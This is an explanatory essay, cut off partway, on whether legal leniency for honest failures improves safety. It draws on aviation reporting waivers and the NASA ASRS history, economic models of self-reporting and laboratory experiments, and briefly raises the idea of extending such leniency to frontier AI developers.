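# Does Legal Leniency for Honest Failures Make High-Risk Technologies Safer?

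## What legal leniency for honest failure means

Legal leniency for honest failure is any rule that removes or reduces the legal consequences of a failure when the person or company responsible was trying to do the job properly. It excludes failures that involve intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The US aviation regulator has offered it since the 1970s to people who report what went wrong. Environmental regulation, medical device and drug law, and China's fault-tolerance rules contain other versions. The question now arises whether to offer it to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Supporters expect leniency to reveal hidden dangers, while critics expect people who face no penalty to take less care.

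Both expectations appeared in a dispute over a pilot who flew 1,200 feet too high. On 19 June 1994 Captain Richard Merrell was climbing out of Los Angeles in a Northwest Airlines jet, cleared to 17,000 feet. Air traffic control then cleared a different aircraft to 23,000 feet, and Merrell thought the instruction was for him. He read it back over the radio, which should have exposed the error, but the other pilot read it back at the same moment, so the controller never heard Merrell. The controller noticed the climb and ordered him back to 17,000 feet, but before Merrell could comply he had reached 18,200 feet and lost the required separation from other traffic. Nobody was injured. These facts come from the federal appeals court ruling in the case, *Garvey v. National Transportation Safety Board* (D.C. Circuit, 1999).

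A pilot in that position has ten days to decide whether to report. NASA collects the reports in confidence on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), a timely report spares the pilot a fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent. Merrell had filed a timely report, so the FAA waived any sanction, but it still asked for a formal finding that he had broken the rules. Under the 2021 terms, a pilot with such a finding in the previous five years cannot claim the waiver.

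An administrative law judge held that Merrell had been careless. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which hears pilots' appeals, disagreed, finding that he had made "an error of perception" despite following every procedure that could have caught it. The FAA replied that an unexplained mishearing implies inattention, and that the NTSB's approach would let pilots escape responsibility by claiming to have misheard. The D.C. Circuit sided with the FAA and compared its presumption to the one against a driver who runs a red light and cannot point to something like brake failure. The court based its decision on the NTSB's duty to defer to the FAA's reasonable reading of its own regulations, so it did not settle which approach makes flying safer. When the NTSB (2000) closed the case, its vice chairman concurred reluctantly and warned that the outcome would reduce communication between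 pilots and controllers and eventually make flying less safe.

### Where honest failure ends

In ordinary legal usage, a person acts intentionally if they mean to break the rule or cause the harm, and recklessly if they see a serious risk and take it anyway. Negligence requires neither intent nor awareness of a risk. A negligent person takes less care than a reasonable member of the same trade would, and gross negligence is an extreme case of this. Because honest failure excludes only gross negligence and worse, it includes a good deal of ordinary carelessness. The FAA considered Merrell careless but still waived his sanction, because its terms for doing so depend on whether a violation was inadvertent.

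Psychologists classify the same conduct differently. In *Drawing the Line*, a paper on Dutch aviation reporting, Hudson separates slips and lapses, where someone carries out a good plan incorrectly, from mistakes, where someone carries out the wrong plan. NASA's *Altitude Deviations and Misperceptions* (2022) describes a slip in which an airline captain wrote down the correct altimeter setting, 29.32, but dialled in 30.32 and probably descended to less than 1,000 feet above the ground before the first officer caught the error. Merrell made a mistake in Hudson's sense, because he flew a competent climb based on a false belief.

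Hudson argues that most violations, meaning departures from a rule or procedure, are honest failures too. Some workers do not know the rule, some face a rule that nobody could follow in the circumstances, and some cut corners because they believe their employer wants the job done. The conduct that clearly falls outside leniency is then limited to sabotage, drunkenness, horseplay, and signing off equipment without checking it.

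Safety specialists use the term "just culture" for the principle that people should not be punished for honest errors but should be punished for recklessness and intentional violations. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) makes this principle part of aviation law. It protects people from punishment for acts "commensurate with their experience and training", but not for wilful misconduct or for a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" that amounts to a profound failure of professional responsibility.

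Almost every word in that exception requires someone to make a judgement, which Dekker (2008), in *Just culture*, takes to be the central problem. He argues that people judge an act to be negligent rather than discover negligence in it. A standard definition refers to the "normal" standard, "reasonable" care and the "prudent" person, and each of these terms is itself open to argument. He therefore thinks that who draws the line matters more than where it is drawn. An earlier European directive required states not to prosecute people over what they had reported except in cases of gross negligence, but left the states' own courts to decide what gross negligence was. The later wording has not removed the difficulty. A Lund University thesis, *A system safety perspective of 'Gross Negligence'* (2023), concluded that a single European understanding of the boundary is unrealistic.

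Whoever decides whether a failure was honest usually already knows its outcome. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was, and Hudson describes how people who know that an accident happened overestimate how much weight the paths leading to it deserved beforehand. He corrects for this with the substitution test, which checks whether a significant proportion of people with the same training would have done the same thing in the same circumstances. He writes that when a Singapore Airlines crew took off from the wrong runway at Taipei, with disastrous results, the error looked like a one-off lapse until it emerged that another crew had made it the evening before, and that it had happened earlier still, without anyone reporting it to the airport.

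Hudson would have the profession and prosecutors jointly write the list of unacceptable acts in advance, including only acts that people can recognise as wrong whatever the outcome. This removes much of the hindsight but still requires judgement, because his own list includes "reckless behaviours". The alternatives that Dekker considers also have drawbacks. A prosecutor who works inside the regulator understands the work, but the regulator may want a pilot to take the blame for its own poor oversight. A professional disciplinary board may sacrifice a member to protect the profession's standing.

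### The forms of leniency

Public debate often uses "immunity" for several rules that forgive different people for different things.

| Form | Who benefits | Who grants it | What it covers | Usual condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty waiver | A person or a company | A regulator | Fines, suspensions and similar penalties | A prompt report of an inadvertent violation |
| First-failure waiver | A person or company with a clean record | A regulator | The same penalties | No earlier violation on record |
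| Immunity from lawsuits | A company or a professional | A legislature or the courts | Claims for damages by injured people | Whatever the law sets, not necessarily a report |
| Confidentiality | The reporter, and others the report names | The body that receives the report | Release of the report or of names | Use of the protected channel |
| Safe harbour | Anyone who meets the stated terms | A legislature or a regulator | Whatever the rule lists | Terms fixed in advance, such as prompt disclosure and repair |

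Real programmes combine these forms. The FAA waives the penalty for a first failure, with earlier failures no longer counting after five years, and the waiver comes with confidentiality. NASA returns the strip of the form bearing the reporter's name, keeps no copy, and will not identify anyone to the FAA. Neither protection covers accidents or crimes, and NASA forwards those reports with the names attached. If such a programme succeeds, researchers cannot tell from its success alone which form of leniency was responsible.

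A pilot who reports on time can still be denied the waiver for failing to prove that he meets its conditions. Shackelford's *Proving Inadvertence to Support an ASRP Waiver of Sanction*, a law firm's commentary, describes a pilot who faced a 45-day suspension for departing from an altitude clearance. He had reported on time and blamed his equipment. The judge rejected the equipment defence and also held that he had not met his burden of proof for the waiver.

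Confidentiality makes consequences less likely by limiting who finds out about a failure, but unlike the other forms of leniency, it doesn't excuse the failure. Dekker recounts that after New Zealand prosecutors obtained the cockpit voice recorder from a fatal 1995 crash, pilots began disabling the recorders on their flights. But secrecy also keeps information from people with a fair claim to it, and he gives the example of patients and their families.

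A penalty waiver does not affect an injured person's right to sue. Immunity from lawsuits removes some or all of that right, which shifts the cost of the failure from whoever caused it to whoever suffered it. A law can provide one or both. A European Union regulation requires member states, subject to national criminal law, not to bring proceedings over inadvertent violations that they learn of only through a report. It lets each state decide whether to extend protection to civil suits, and it forbids employers to penalise staff for what they report.

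The argument about care depends partly on whether leniency protects a person or a company. A pilot who grows careless risks his own life, but a manufacturer's managers generally don't risk theirs. US aviation has separate routes to leniency for companies, including the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2016), which covers manufacturers that disclose their own apparent violations. A company's disclosure can also protect an employee. The policy quoted by the D.C. Circuit (2009), in an appeal by a pilot named Moshea, covered employees only if their violation was related to the employer's own deficiency and they reported it to the employer immediately.

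### Two claims and three outcomes

Supporters of leniency predict that reporting will rise because people will no longer fear the consequences, that care will stay about the same because nobody chooses to mishear a clearance, and that harm will fall because someone will repair the dangers the reports reveal. Hudson finds no evidence that the threat of prosecution makes aviation professionals more careful. According to research Dekker cites, such threats deter people from reporting errors but not from making them. Reports can also contain information that no radar track does. In one report that NASA published, a crew cleared to 3,000 feet had descended towards 2,000, and the pilot handling the radio wrote of having either missed the altitude assignment or failed to read it back properly.

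Critics predict that leniency will create moral hazard, in which people take less care because someone else bears the consequences of failure. Dangerous events would then become more common, and harm would rise unless the lessons from extra reports prevented more accidents than the carelessness added. After a 1996 airliner fire that killed 110 people, the editor of *Aviation Week and Space Technology*, quoted by Dekker, defended prosecution by saying there "has to be some fear". Some critics also dispute the prediction that leniency will increase reporting, arguing that people have no reason to report anything if any conduct is tolerated.

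Both sides can be partly right. Leniency might increase reporting and also reduce care, in which case harm could rise or fall. Only the change in harm shows whether a rule made a technology safer. Reporting and care help explain that change. Care is the hardest of the three to observe because it can be measured only indirectly, through evidence such as inspection results, maintenance hours and spending on training.

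### Why report counts mislead

Reports are much easier to count than harm, and they are the figure that reporting programmes most readily produce. The trouble is that the number of reports is the product of two unknowns:

reports = events × share of events reported

A regulator that sees only the number of reports cannot tell whether dangerous events become more or less common after it introduces a waiver. Suppose 100 dangerous events happen in a year and people report 10% of them, so the regulator receives 10 reports. It then introduces a waiver. If 80 events happen the next year and people report 50%, the regulator receives 40 reports, and events have fallen by 20%. If 160 events happen and people report 25%, it also receives 40 reports, but events have risen by 60%.

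NASA gives much the same warning about its own data. It receives several thousand reports of altitude deviations a year, but NASA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Reports* (2026) says these may be more than half of all deviations or only a small fraction, so the count is only a minimum. An FAA guide to the same database advises against using it to determine trends. Lynch (2025), in *ACSF*, reported that submissions to a smaller programme for charter operators dipped to 1,072 in the first half of 2025. That dip could reflect fewer errors or less willingness to admit to them.

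The timing of a rise in reports can sometimes show whether people are making more mistakes or just reporting more of them. Denmark passed a law in 2001 that gave aviation staff immunity if they reported an incident within 72 hours, with exceptions for accidents, sabotage and substance abuse. Reported losses of separation between aircraft rose from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50 two years later, according to an official at the Danish air navigation company whom Hudson quotes. The new system received 20 reports in its first 24 hours, and controllers could hardly have become careless that quickly, so people were reporting events they would previously have kept to themselves. The figures cannot show whether Danish skies became safer.

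To learn that, a researcher needs an outcome that is recorded whether or not the people involved report it, such as deaths, crashes or deviations that radar logs automatically. Even then, a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead, because other things change in the meantime. Reports to NASA fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020 because the pandemic disrupted flying. If the reporting rules had changed in January 2020, a researcher could have wrongly attributed the drop to the new rules.

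The usual remedy is difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in a group affected by a new rule with the change in a similar, unaffected group. Suppose one set of airlines gets a waiver, and its serious incidents, as recorded by radar, fall from 50 to 40 a year. Over the same period, incidents at a similar set of airlines without the waiver fall from 50 to 45. The estimated effect of the waiver is the difference between the two declines, 10 minus 5, or 5 fewer incidents a year. A shock that affects both groups equally, as a pandemic might, cancels out in the subtraction.

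This method assumes that, without the new rule, the two groups would have changed by the same amount. Nobody can check this directly, so researchers look at whether the groups were moving in parallel in earlier years. The assumption is weakest where companies volunteer for leniency, because those that sign up may already have been improving faster than the rest. The method also cannot make up for a bad measure. For example, a study that applies it to the number of reports estimates only how the rule changed that number, so the regulator still cannot tell what the difference between 10 and 40 reports means for safety.

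## What theory and laboratory experiments predict

Economists have modelled self-reporting since the early 1990s, mostly for pollution and workplace safety. Their central result is that a regulator can persuade firms to report failures without making them much less careful, if it reduces the penalty by the right amount and doesn't abolish it.

The models build on Gary Becker's 1968 argument that it is cheaper to catch a few offenders and fine them heavily than to catch them all, because firms are deterred by the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) adds a choice for someone who has caused harm, who can report it and pay a fixed amount or say nothing and risk a larger fine. Arun Malik had published a related model of self-reporting by polluters in 1993.

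### The right size of discount

Suppose a regulator catches an unreported failure with probability p and then imposes a fine F. For a failure that the firm reports, it charges a smaller fine, r. A firm that has just failed will report if

r ≤ p × F

because p × F is what silence costs on average.

Before any failure, the firm has to decide whether to pay for care. Say that care costs c and lowers the chance of failure by d. If the firm did fail, it would choose whichever was cheaper, reporting or silence, so care is worth buying if

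d × (the smaller of r and pF) > c

Without a discount for reporting, the smaller amount is pF. If the regulator sets r equal to pF, the smaller amount is still pF, so the firm takes as much care as before but no longer has a reason to hide a failure. In practice the regulator would set r slightly below pF to give firms a positive reason to report, even though this would make them slightly less careful. In this model, cutting the fine further would only weaken the reason to be careful, because every firm already reports.

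Kaplow and Shavell derive the result for people who choose to commit a harmful act, then show that it also holds for accidents, where precautions reduce the chance of harm and people report the harm when it happens. The result also holds when firms dislike risk. Such firms will pay somewhat more than pF to settle the matter, so the regulator can charge them more.

The discount's benefit to society differs from paper to paper. Kaplow and Shavell emphasise cheaper enforcement, since inspectors need not examine firms that have already confessed. According to Murphy and Stranlund (2005), in *An Investigation of Voluntary Discovery and Disclosure of Environmental Violations*, Malik argues that regulators punish more violations but have to uncover fewer of them, and that a firm which has admitted a violation is less likely to contest the penalty. Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting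 in optimal law enforcement*, identifies the benefit that matters most for safety. In his model, firms that report always clean up, while firms that stay silent clean up only if the regulator catches them. Reporting can therefore reduce harm even if firms take no more care than before.

### A worked example

A hypothetical firm faces a $10m fine if the regulator discovers a failure it has hidden. The chance of discovery is 20%, so hiding a failure costs the firm $2m on average. The firm can spend $0.1m on precautions that cut its chance of failure from 10% to 4%.

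If the regulator offers no discount for reporting, care saves the firm 0.06 × $2m = $0.12m in expected penalties. This is more than care costs, so the firm pays for it, but does not report the failures that still occur. If the fine for a reported failure is $1.9m, the firm reports its failures and still pays for care, which saves it 0.06 × $1.9m = $0.114m. If the regulator fully forgives reported failures, the firm also reports them, but it stops paying for care because care no longer saves it anything.

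The firm stays silent if the fine after reporting is above $2m, and it stops buying care if that fine is below 0.1 / 0.06 = $1.67m. The regulator therefore has to take between 80% and 83% off the original $10m. Halving the fine would produce no reports. Kaplow and Shavell suspect that real discounts often fail in the same way, because they are modest even where firms have a good chance of escaping punishment.

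Lawsuits can deter a firm from reporting a failure even when the regulator waives the whole penalty. Suppose that disclosure exposes the firm to $3m in claims that it would otherwise escape. Reporting then costs $3m and silence costs $2m, so the firm stays silent. The regulator would have to pay it more than $1m to make reporting the better choice. Research by Peng Sun of Duke University, described in ESMT Berlin's *How to make firms disclose environmental violations* (2018), supports paying for reports. It found that rewards that decline between inspections were the most efficient way to uncover violations. In the example, though, paying a firm that faced no lawsuits would make failure profitable.

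The table applies each rule to 100 identical firms, each with one chance to fail.

| Rule | Firm pays for care | Firm reports | Failures | Failures the regulator learns of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discount | Yes | No | 4 | 0.8 |
| Reported fine of $5m | Yes | No | 4 | 0.8 |
| Reported fine of $1.9m | Yes | Yes | 4 | 4 |
| Full forgiveness | No | Yes | 10 | 10 |
| Full forgiveness, with $3m in lawsuits after a report | Yes | No | 4 | 0.8 |

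Full forgiveness produces the most reports, but compared with the $1.9m fine it adds six failures as well as six reports. Each extra report would therefore have to prevent one failure elsewhere to keep the total number of failures from rising. A report could do that if it exposed a defect in equipment that hundreds of firms use, but is much less likely to if it described one firm's neglected maintenance.

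This is moral hazard, and it doesn't require bad faith. A firm that declines to spend $0.1m on an extra check is at most negligent, and ordinary negligence counts as honest failure, so the waiver would cover the decision it encourages. Moral hazard does require a decision, however, so it doesn't affect slips such as mishearing a clearance. It can affect training budgets, maintenance schedules and the number of people checking a design, because somebody chooses these in advance and can take the likely penalty into account.

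Livernois and McKenna (1996), by contrast, found plausible conditions in which lower fines for non-compliance lead to more compliance. They wanted to explain why so many firms comply with pollution standards when the expected penalties are low, so they added self-reporting and a regulator with enforcement powers to the standard model. In their model, the cheapest way to hold pollution to a given level is to set the fine for non-compliance at zero. The loss of care in the worked example therefore follows from assuming that the penalty is the firm's only reason to take care and that the regulator does nothing with a report except collect the fine.

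### A waiver for the first failure

In the worked example, a firm has only a weak reason to save a first-failure waiver, even though it can use the waiver only once. This weakens the case for the waiver as a compromise.

Suppose the waiver forgives one reported failure over two periods, and each later one brings a $1.9m fine. In the second period, a firm that still has its waiver doesn't buy care, since a failure would cost it nothing. A firm that has used its waiver buys care for $0.1m and still has a 4% chance of paying the fine, so it expects to spend 0.1 + 0.04 × 1.9 = $0.176m. An unused waiver is therefore worth $0.176m at the start of the second period. Care in the first period lowers the chance of losing the waiver by six percentage points, which is worth 0.06 × 0.176, or about $0.011m. Care costs about nine times as much, so the firm doesn't buy it in the first period.

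Among 100 such firms, 10 would fail in the first period. In the second, 9 of the 90 firms that still had their waivers would fail, and the other 10, now careful, would have 0.4 failures between them. The total would be 19.4 failures, compared with 8 if every reported failure had cost $1.9m from the start.

A longer horizon makes the waiver more valuable, but not by enough to justify the cost of care for most firms. A careless firm with a 10% chance of failure would keep a permanent waiver for ten periods on average and save $0.176m in each, or $1.76m in all. Protecting that sum is worth 0.06 × 1.76 = $0.106m, barely more than the cost of care. If the firm valued each period just 1% less than the one before, care would no longer be worth its cost. A waiver that becomes available again after some years, like the FAA's, is worth even less to protect because its loss is temporary.

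The example leaves out the firm's own losses, which may matter more than any fine. If a failure also destroyed $2m of the firm's equipment, care would save an additional 0.06 × $2m = $0.12m on average and would be worth paying for even with full forgiveness. Concern for its reputation gives the firm another reason to prevent failures if it expects customers to hear about them anyway, but another reason to stay silent if customers would hear only through its report. Competitors and their customers may benefit from what they learn from the report, but the firm doesn't, so it has no reason to count that benefit when deciding whether to report.

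Regulators can also reward firms that report violations with more lenient enforcement later. Stafford (2008), in *Self-Policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime*, modelled this for firms that commit both deliberate and inadvertent violations, and found that it makes them audit themselves more, disclose more and repair more. In the worked example, a promise of future leniency would act like a further cut in the fine for a reported violation, so the regulator would have to include it when setting the discount.

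### Where the result weakens

A fine cannot exceed what the firm can pay, so Kaplow and Shavell's model caps the penalty at the offender's wealth. For a firm worth $50m whose failure would do $1bn of damage, with the same 20% chance of detection, the largest expected penalty is $10m. Cutting the chance of failure by six percentage points is therefore worth at most $0.6m to the firm, but $60m to everyone else. A well-chosen discount would still bring in reports, but the firm would take far too little care. The same problem arises inside companies, because employees can rarely pay for the harm they cause. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) describes Jennifer Arlen's proposal to address this by making the company's fine depend on how well it monitored its staff.

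Trouble also starts when the chance of detection is close to zero. If the regulator in the worked example catches only 1% of hidden failures, silence costs $0.1m on average. The reported fine has to be below that, and at that level care saves the firm at most $0.006m. To make care worth buying again, the regulator would have to raise the fine for hidden failures above $167m. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Perverse Effect of Corporate Leniency Programs* (2026) starts from the same difficulty. Where violations are hard to detect and penalties limited, breaking the law can be profitable, and its authors argue that corporate governance practices can then undermine leniency policies. Field evidence fits the models here, since firms disclose most when they fear getting caught, according to the studies reviewed by Toffel and Short (2007), in *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?*

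However, weak detection is also the best argument for forgiving everything. With a 1% chance of detection, the firm wasn't paying for precautions anyway, because a fine was too unlikely. Full forgiveness would leave the number of failures at 10 per 100 firms and raise the number the regulator learned of from 0.1 to 10. A waiver reduces care only if the threat of a fine was making firms more careful. Whether it was is an empirical question, and the answer depends on how good the regulator's inspectors are and on what the firm stands to lose from the failure itself.

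If the regulator could tell careful firms from careless ones, it could forgive a careful firm completely and charge a careless one $1.9m. Care would cost the firm $0.1m and carelessness would cost it 0.1 × 1.9 = $0.19m on average, so the firm would choose care. This is the economic case for just culture, and it is strong because the policy produces both reports and care without punishing anyone who did the job properly. But it depends on the regulator recognising carelessness. If the regulator did so in only half of the careless firms' failures, carelessness would cost $0.095m on average, less than care would, so the firm would skip it. A higher penalty could compensate, but any careful firm that the regulator misjudged would then pay more too. Carelessness can be hard to judge even when the facts are known, as when the FAA and the NTSB had the same facts but disagreed about whether Captain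 Merrell had been careless.

Finally, a firm cannot report a failure it hasn't noticed. Kaplow and Shavell give the example of a firm that doesn't know one of its chemicals is a regulated toxic substance, but their main model assumes that people know what they have done. Finding out can be expensive for large companies. Pfaff and Sanchirico point out that Occidental Petroleum had to monitor 140,000 possible leak points at its Texas facilities, which produced between four and seven million data points. They add that firms may fear investigating because internal records can end up with regulators or opponents in court.

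The fine for a reported failure must be low enough to offset the firm's cost of investigating whether it has failed. In the worked example, even a small cost stops the scheme from working. A firm that doesn't investigate expects to pay $0.18m in total, made up of $0.1m for care and a 4% chance of costs averaging $2m. If investigating costs $0.02m, the firm will do it only if the fine for a reported failure is $1.6m or less. But the firm stops paying for care when that fine is below $1.67m, so no fine makes it both investigate and take care.

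### Experiments with cartels

Economists have tested these ideas in laboratories, where they can count hidden failures as well as reported ones. Most of the experiments concern cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree to keep prices high. Many competition authorities offer leniency to a cartel member that confesses.

In *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2008), pairs of participants played a repeated pricing game. Each player earned 100 points a round if both charged the competitive price of 3, and 180 if both charged 9. A player who charged 7 while the other charged 9 earned 296 and left the other with 20. The players could discuss prices if both agreed to, and doing so counted as forming a cartel. In one version of the game, cartels were legal. In a second, members risked a fine. In a third, the first to confess escaped the fine, and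 in a fourth, the first to confess also received a reward.

Fines alone reduced the number of cartels but raised average prices. Players used reports to punish partners who had undercut them, and the threat of being reported held the surviving cartels together. Leniency further reduced the number of cartels and lowered average prices again, though not below their level when cartels were legal. Rewards lowered prices to the competitive level. Bigoni and colleagues warn that a very generous policy could produce many confessions while encouraging people to form cartels.

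Other experiments have produced different results. Hinloopen and Soetevent (2008), in *Laboratory evidence on the effectiveness of corporate leniency programs*, found that leniency reduced the number of cartels and made the remaining ones less successful at keeping prices up. Their participants played in groups of three and could not confess until the others had seen their prices. Dijkstra, Haan and Schoonbeek (2020), in *Leniency Programs and the Design of Antitrust*, let participants talk freely instead of using a restricted set of messages, and found that leniency had little effect. If the results depend this much on how participants can communicate, they are weak evidence even about real cartels.

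Cartel leniency games are a worse guide to honest failure than to collusion. Leniency can deter cartels because each member risks a partner confessing first and leaving the others to pay the fines. A firm whose valve fails usually has no accomplice to fear, and a waiver makes its failure cheaper. The games also leave out investigation, since cartel members already know what they did, and they include no choice about how much to spend on care.

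### Experiments with accidents

Murphy and Stranlund's experiment comes much closer. In it, 180 students at the University of Massachusetts each ran an imaginary production process and chose the chance of an accident, from 5% to 95%, earning less if they chose a lower risk. The experimenters audited with a 60% probability and fined students $2.50 for any accident they found, so an unreported accident cost $1.50 on average. Every student played seven versions of the game. In six, students could commit to reporting any accident in return for a smaller fine. In three of those six, they first had to pay $0.20 to find out whether an accident had happened.

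| Reported fine | Cost of finding out | Students who chose to report | Expected accidents | Expected fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No option to report | None | – | 91.7 | 55.0 |
| $2.35 | None | 38 | 82.9 | 58.0 |
| $1.50 | None | 79 | 91.2 | 72.1 |
| $0.97 | None | 117 | 111.6 | 98.2 |
| $1.50 | $0.20 | 66 | 86.2 | 66.7 |
| $0.97 | $0.20 | 94 | 98.5 | 82.8 |
| $0.60 | $0.20 | 134 | 118.7 | 109.3 |

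The central result fit the data well. At a reported fine of $1.50, equal to pF, the expected number of accidents was almost the same as with no option to report, and far more of them were discovered. The number of audits needed also fell, from 108 to 82. The data also supported the prediction about unnoticed failures. When students had to pay to find out whether a failure had occurred, the fine that should have left them indifferent was $0.97, and accidents rose from 91.7 to 98.5.

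In the model, every firm switches from silence to reporting once r falls to pF, so the regulator never has to trade care for reports. In the laboratory, only 44% of the students reported at that point. Cutting the fine to $0.97 raised the share to 65%, but accidents rose by 22%. Even then, about a third of the students stayed silent when reporting was plainly cheaper on average, perhaps because some enjoyed the gamble. A regulator facing firms like these would have to accept less care to get more reports, and decide how much a report was worth.

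Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how the reports are used. At $0.97, expected accidents that escaped a fine fell from about 37 to 13, although the expected total rose by 20. Harm might still fall if someone could use the reports to repair dangerous equipment. The experiment couldn't test this, because the accidents hurt nobody and players couldn't learn from one another's reports. It also didn't include full forgiveness, and the amounts at stake were small.

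In *Designing Self-Reporting Regimes to Encourage Truth Telling*, Friesen and Gangadharan (2012) tested what happens when the discount is too small. Their 115 participants at the University of Queensland faced a $12 fine for a reported accident, while an unreported one cost $7.50 on average. Reporting was therefore against their financial interest, and they reported just 15% of accidents. Nearly half of the participants never reported any. Making reports compulsory raised the share of accidents reported from 10% to 20%, although the financial incentives were the same, apparently because some people who will keep quiet about an accident are less willing to lie about it on a form.

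Participants chose the riskiest setting, which guaranteed an accident, in 33% of rounds after reporting was introduced, up from 23% before. This was unexpected. Reporting was optional and more expensive than silence, so it should not have made anyone less careful. The rounds with reporting always came last, so boredom or growing confidence could explain the change. Participants may also have become more relaxed about accidents once they had an official way to admit them, which the standard model would not account for.

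## Aviation: what happened when immunity was granted, narrowed or withdrawn

Between 1956 and 1979, US regulators made seven changes to the legal position of people who reported near misses. They offered protection, withdrew it, offered more, withdrew that too, restored it, moved the reports to another agency and narrowed the terms. US officials called the protection "immunity", but it was a penalty waiver. Three later changes took place in Denmark and the Netherlands. Each change allows a comparison of reporting before and after, with careers at stake rather than the few dollars in the laboratory experiments. The comparisons are rough because something else usually changed at the same time.

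### Near misses in the air, 1956 to 1971

In 1956 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then wrote US air safety rules, was worried about a growing number of near mid-air collisions and invited pilots to report them, anonymously if they liked. It promised to keep their names confidential and not to use the reports against them. A pilot could still face discipline if the Board learned of a violation another way. The scheme lasted three years. According to the FAA's *Special Civil Air Regulation SR-416A* (1959), which ended it, the Board had decided that further reports would only repeat what it already knew. The FAA had also just set up its own investigations of near misses, which could lead to enforcement action.

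By the late 1960s the FAA believed that pilots were hiding many near misses because they feared punishment. Under its *Near Midair Collision Study* (1968), the FAA promised to take no action against anyone involved in a reported near miss, even if its investigation uncovered a violation. One pilot's report therefore protected both crews and the controller. The FAA also agreed to withhold names from the public on written request. The waiver made no exception for recklessness, so it covered much more than honest failures.

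The FAA planned the study for a single year, then kept extending it. *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969) continued the waiver to the end of 1971 so that the agency could measure whether its new safety procedures were working. The FAA then let the waiver lapse, although *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1972) still promised that the agency would respond to reports with corrective rather than disciplinary action.

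The usual account of what followed comes from a law journal article, Eisenbraun's *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1980). He writes that the FAA revoked the immunity after about a year, that reports then fell dramatically, and that the FAA abandoned the system because it was receiving so little useful information. He gives no counts and relies on congressional testimony from aviation groups that were defending a later waiver. He also dates the revocation about three years too early, since the FAA's circulars show that the immunity ran until 31 December 1971.

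If reports collapsed in 1969, the waiver was still in force, so something else must have caused the collapse. If they collapsed in 1972, the loss of the waiver is a plausible cause, but pilots might also have stopped reporting because of other changes to the system. The FAA cancelled its postage-paid reporting form on the day the waiver ended. In its new instructions, it told pilots to report by radio, by telephone or at an FAA office, asked for their names, and no longer offered to keep those names from the public.

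Even a full set of annual counts would need to be read with care, because the FAA did not always count the reports it received. After it dismissed most of the country's air traffic controllers during a strike in 1981, it often cited a declining number of near-miss reports as a sign that flying was as safe as before. According to *Aviation Safety* (Moore, 1987), a briefing for Congress, a consumer group obtained the raw reports from three of the FAA's nine regions and found many that had never reached the national database. The FAA then raised its figure for 1983 from 286 to 475, and its figure for 1984 from 299 to 589. The increase between the two years was 5% in the original figures and 24% in the corrected ones.

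### Why the FAA's programme failed and NASA's succeeded

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood their clearance and misread the approach chart. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly escaped. They reported it through United's new internal safety programme, and the airline warned its own pilots. According to *ASRS*, a history of NASA's reporting system, there was then no channel for passing the warning to other airlines.

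The crash helped persuade the FAA to start a national programme in May 1975. The programme waived discipline for people who promptly reported an incident and for everyone else involved, except in cases of accidents, crimes, recklessness, gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Very few people used it. The pilots' union had been sceptical from the start and wanted a third party to receive the reports, according to the official FAA chronology reproduced in a former controller's blog post (Get the Flick, *FAA History Lesson*, 2008). Eisenbraun traces part of the distrust to the earlier near-miss study, because pilots and controllers who had contributed to it believed that the FAA had manipulated or omitted their data.

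Within four months the FAA agreed to hand the job to NASA, a research agency with no power to punish anyone. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on 15 April 1976. *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, a summary of its first quarter's work, records 1,464 reports in that period. The head of the controllers' union told Congress that the volume of reports was about ten times what it had been under the FAA's programme.

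The waiver cannot explain the jump, because its terms were much the same in both programmes. The obvious difference was who received the reports. Under the FAA's programme, a pilot had to confess to the agency that could suspend his licence and trust it to keep its word. Under the other, pilots reported to NASA, which removed their names, aiming to do so within 72 hours, and the FAA agreed not to ask for them.

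However, NASA's arrival brought other changes. The FAA persuaded the main unions and pilots' associations to recommend the new system to their members, and in return agreed that the database would not identify airlines or aircraft models. NASA also sent each reporter a receipt and published what it learned. The tenfold rise therefore reflects the combined effect of a trusted recipient, the unions' endorsement and visible results. The comparison is also between a programme in its first year and one that people had already heard about.

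These events show that a waiver achieves little if people distrust whoever receives the report. NASA's system has never operated without a waiver, so the events do not show that it was unnecessary. People who helped run the system disagreed about whether it was needed. John Winant, who chaired the system's advisory subcommittee, told Congress in 1979 that the FAA, NASA and the aviation groups had all judged the waiver "an absolutely critical incentive". Reynard, writing as the system's director in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, recalls that the aviation community had not specifically asked for the waiver.

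Reynard distinguishes use immunity from transactional immunity. Under use immunity, the FAA cannot use a report as evidence. Under transactional immunity, the FAA will not punish the violation at all, however it learned of it. He thinks a reporting system could conceivably succeed without transactional immunity, but considers use immunity essential.

The two protections matter to different pilots. A controller watched Captain Merrell climb through his assigned altitude, so confidentiality could not hide his mistake, and only the waiver could save him from a penalty. A pilot whose error nobody noticed already has a good chance of escaping punishment. He needs to know that reporting will not give him away, and the waiver insures him in case somebody did notice. His report is more valuable to a regulator because it reveals an event that would otherwise have stayed unknown. If Reynard is right,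 use immunity is enough to obtain that report.

### The 1979 dispute

NASA's designers had expected about 2,000 reports a year but received more than 5,000. About 70% contained information about human error. Even so, in March 1979 Langhorne Bond, the head of the FAA, proposed abolishing the waiver and keeping only the confidentiality. The FAA would then have been free to punish any violation it discovered on its own, as the Civil Aeronautics Board had been in 1956.

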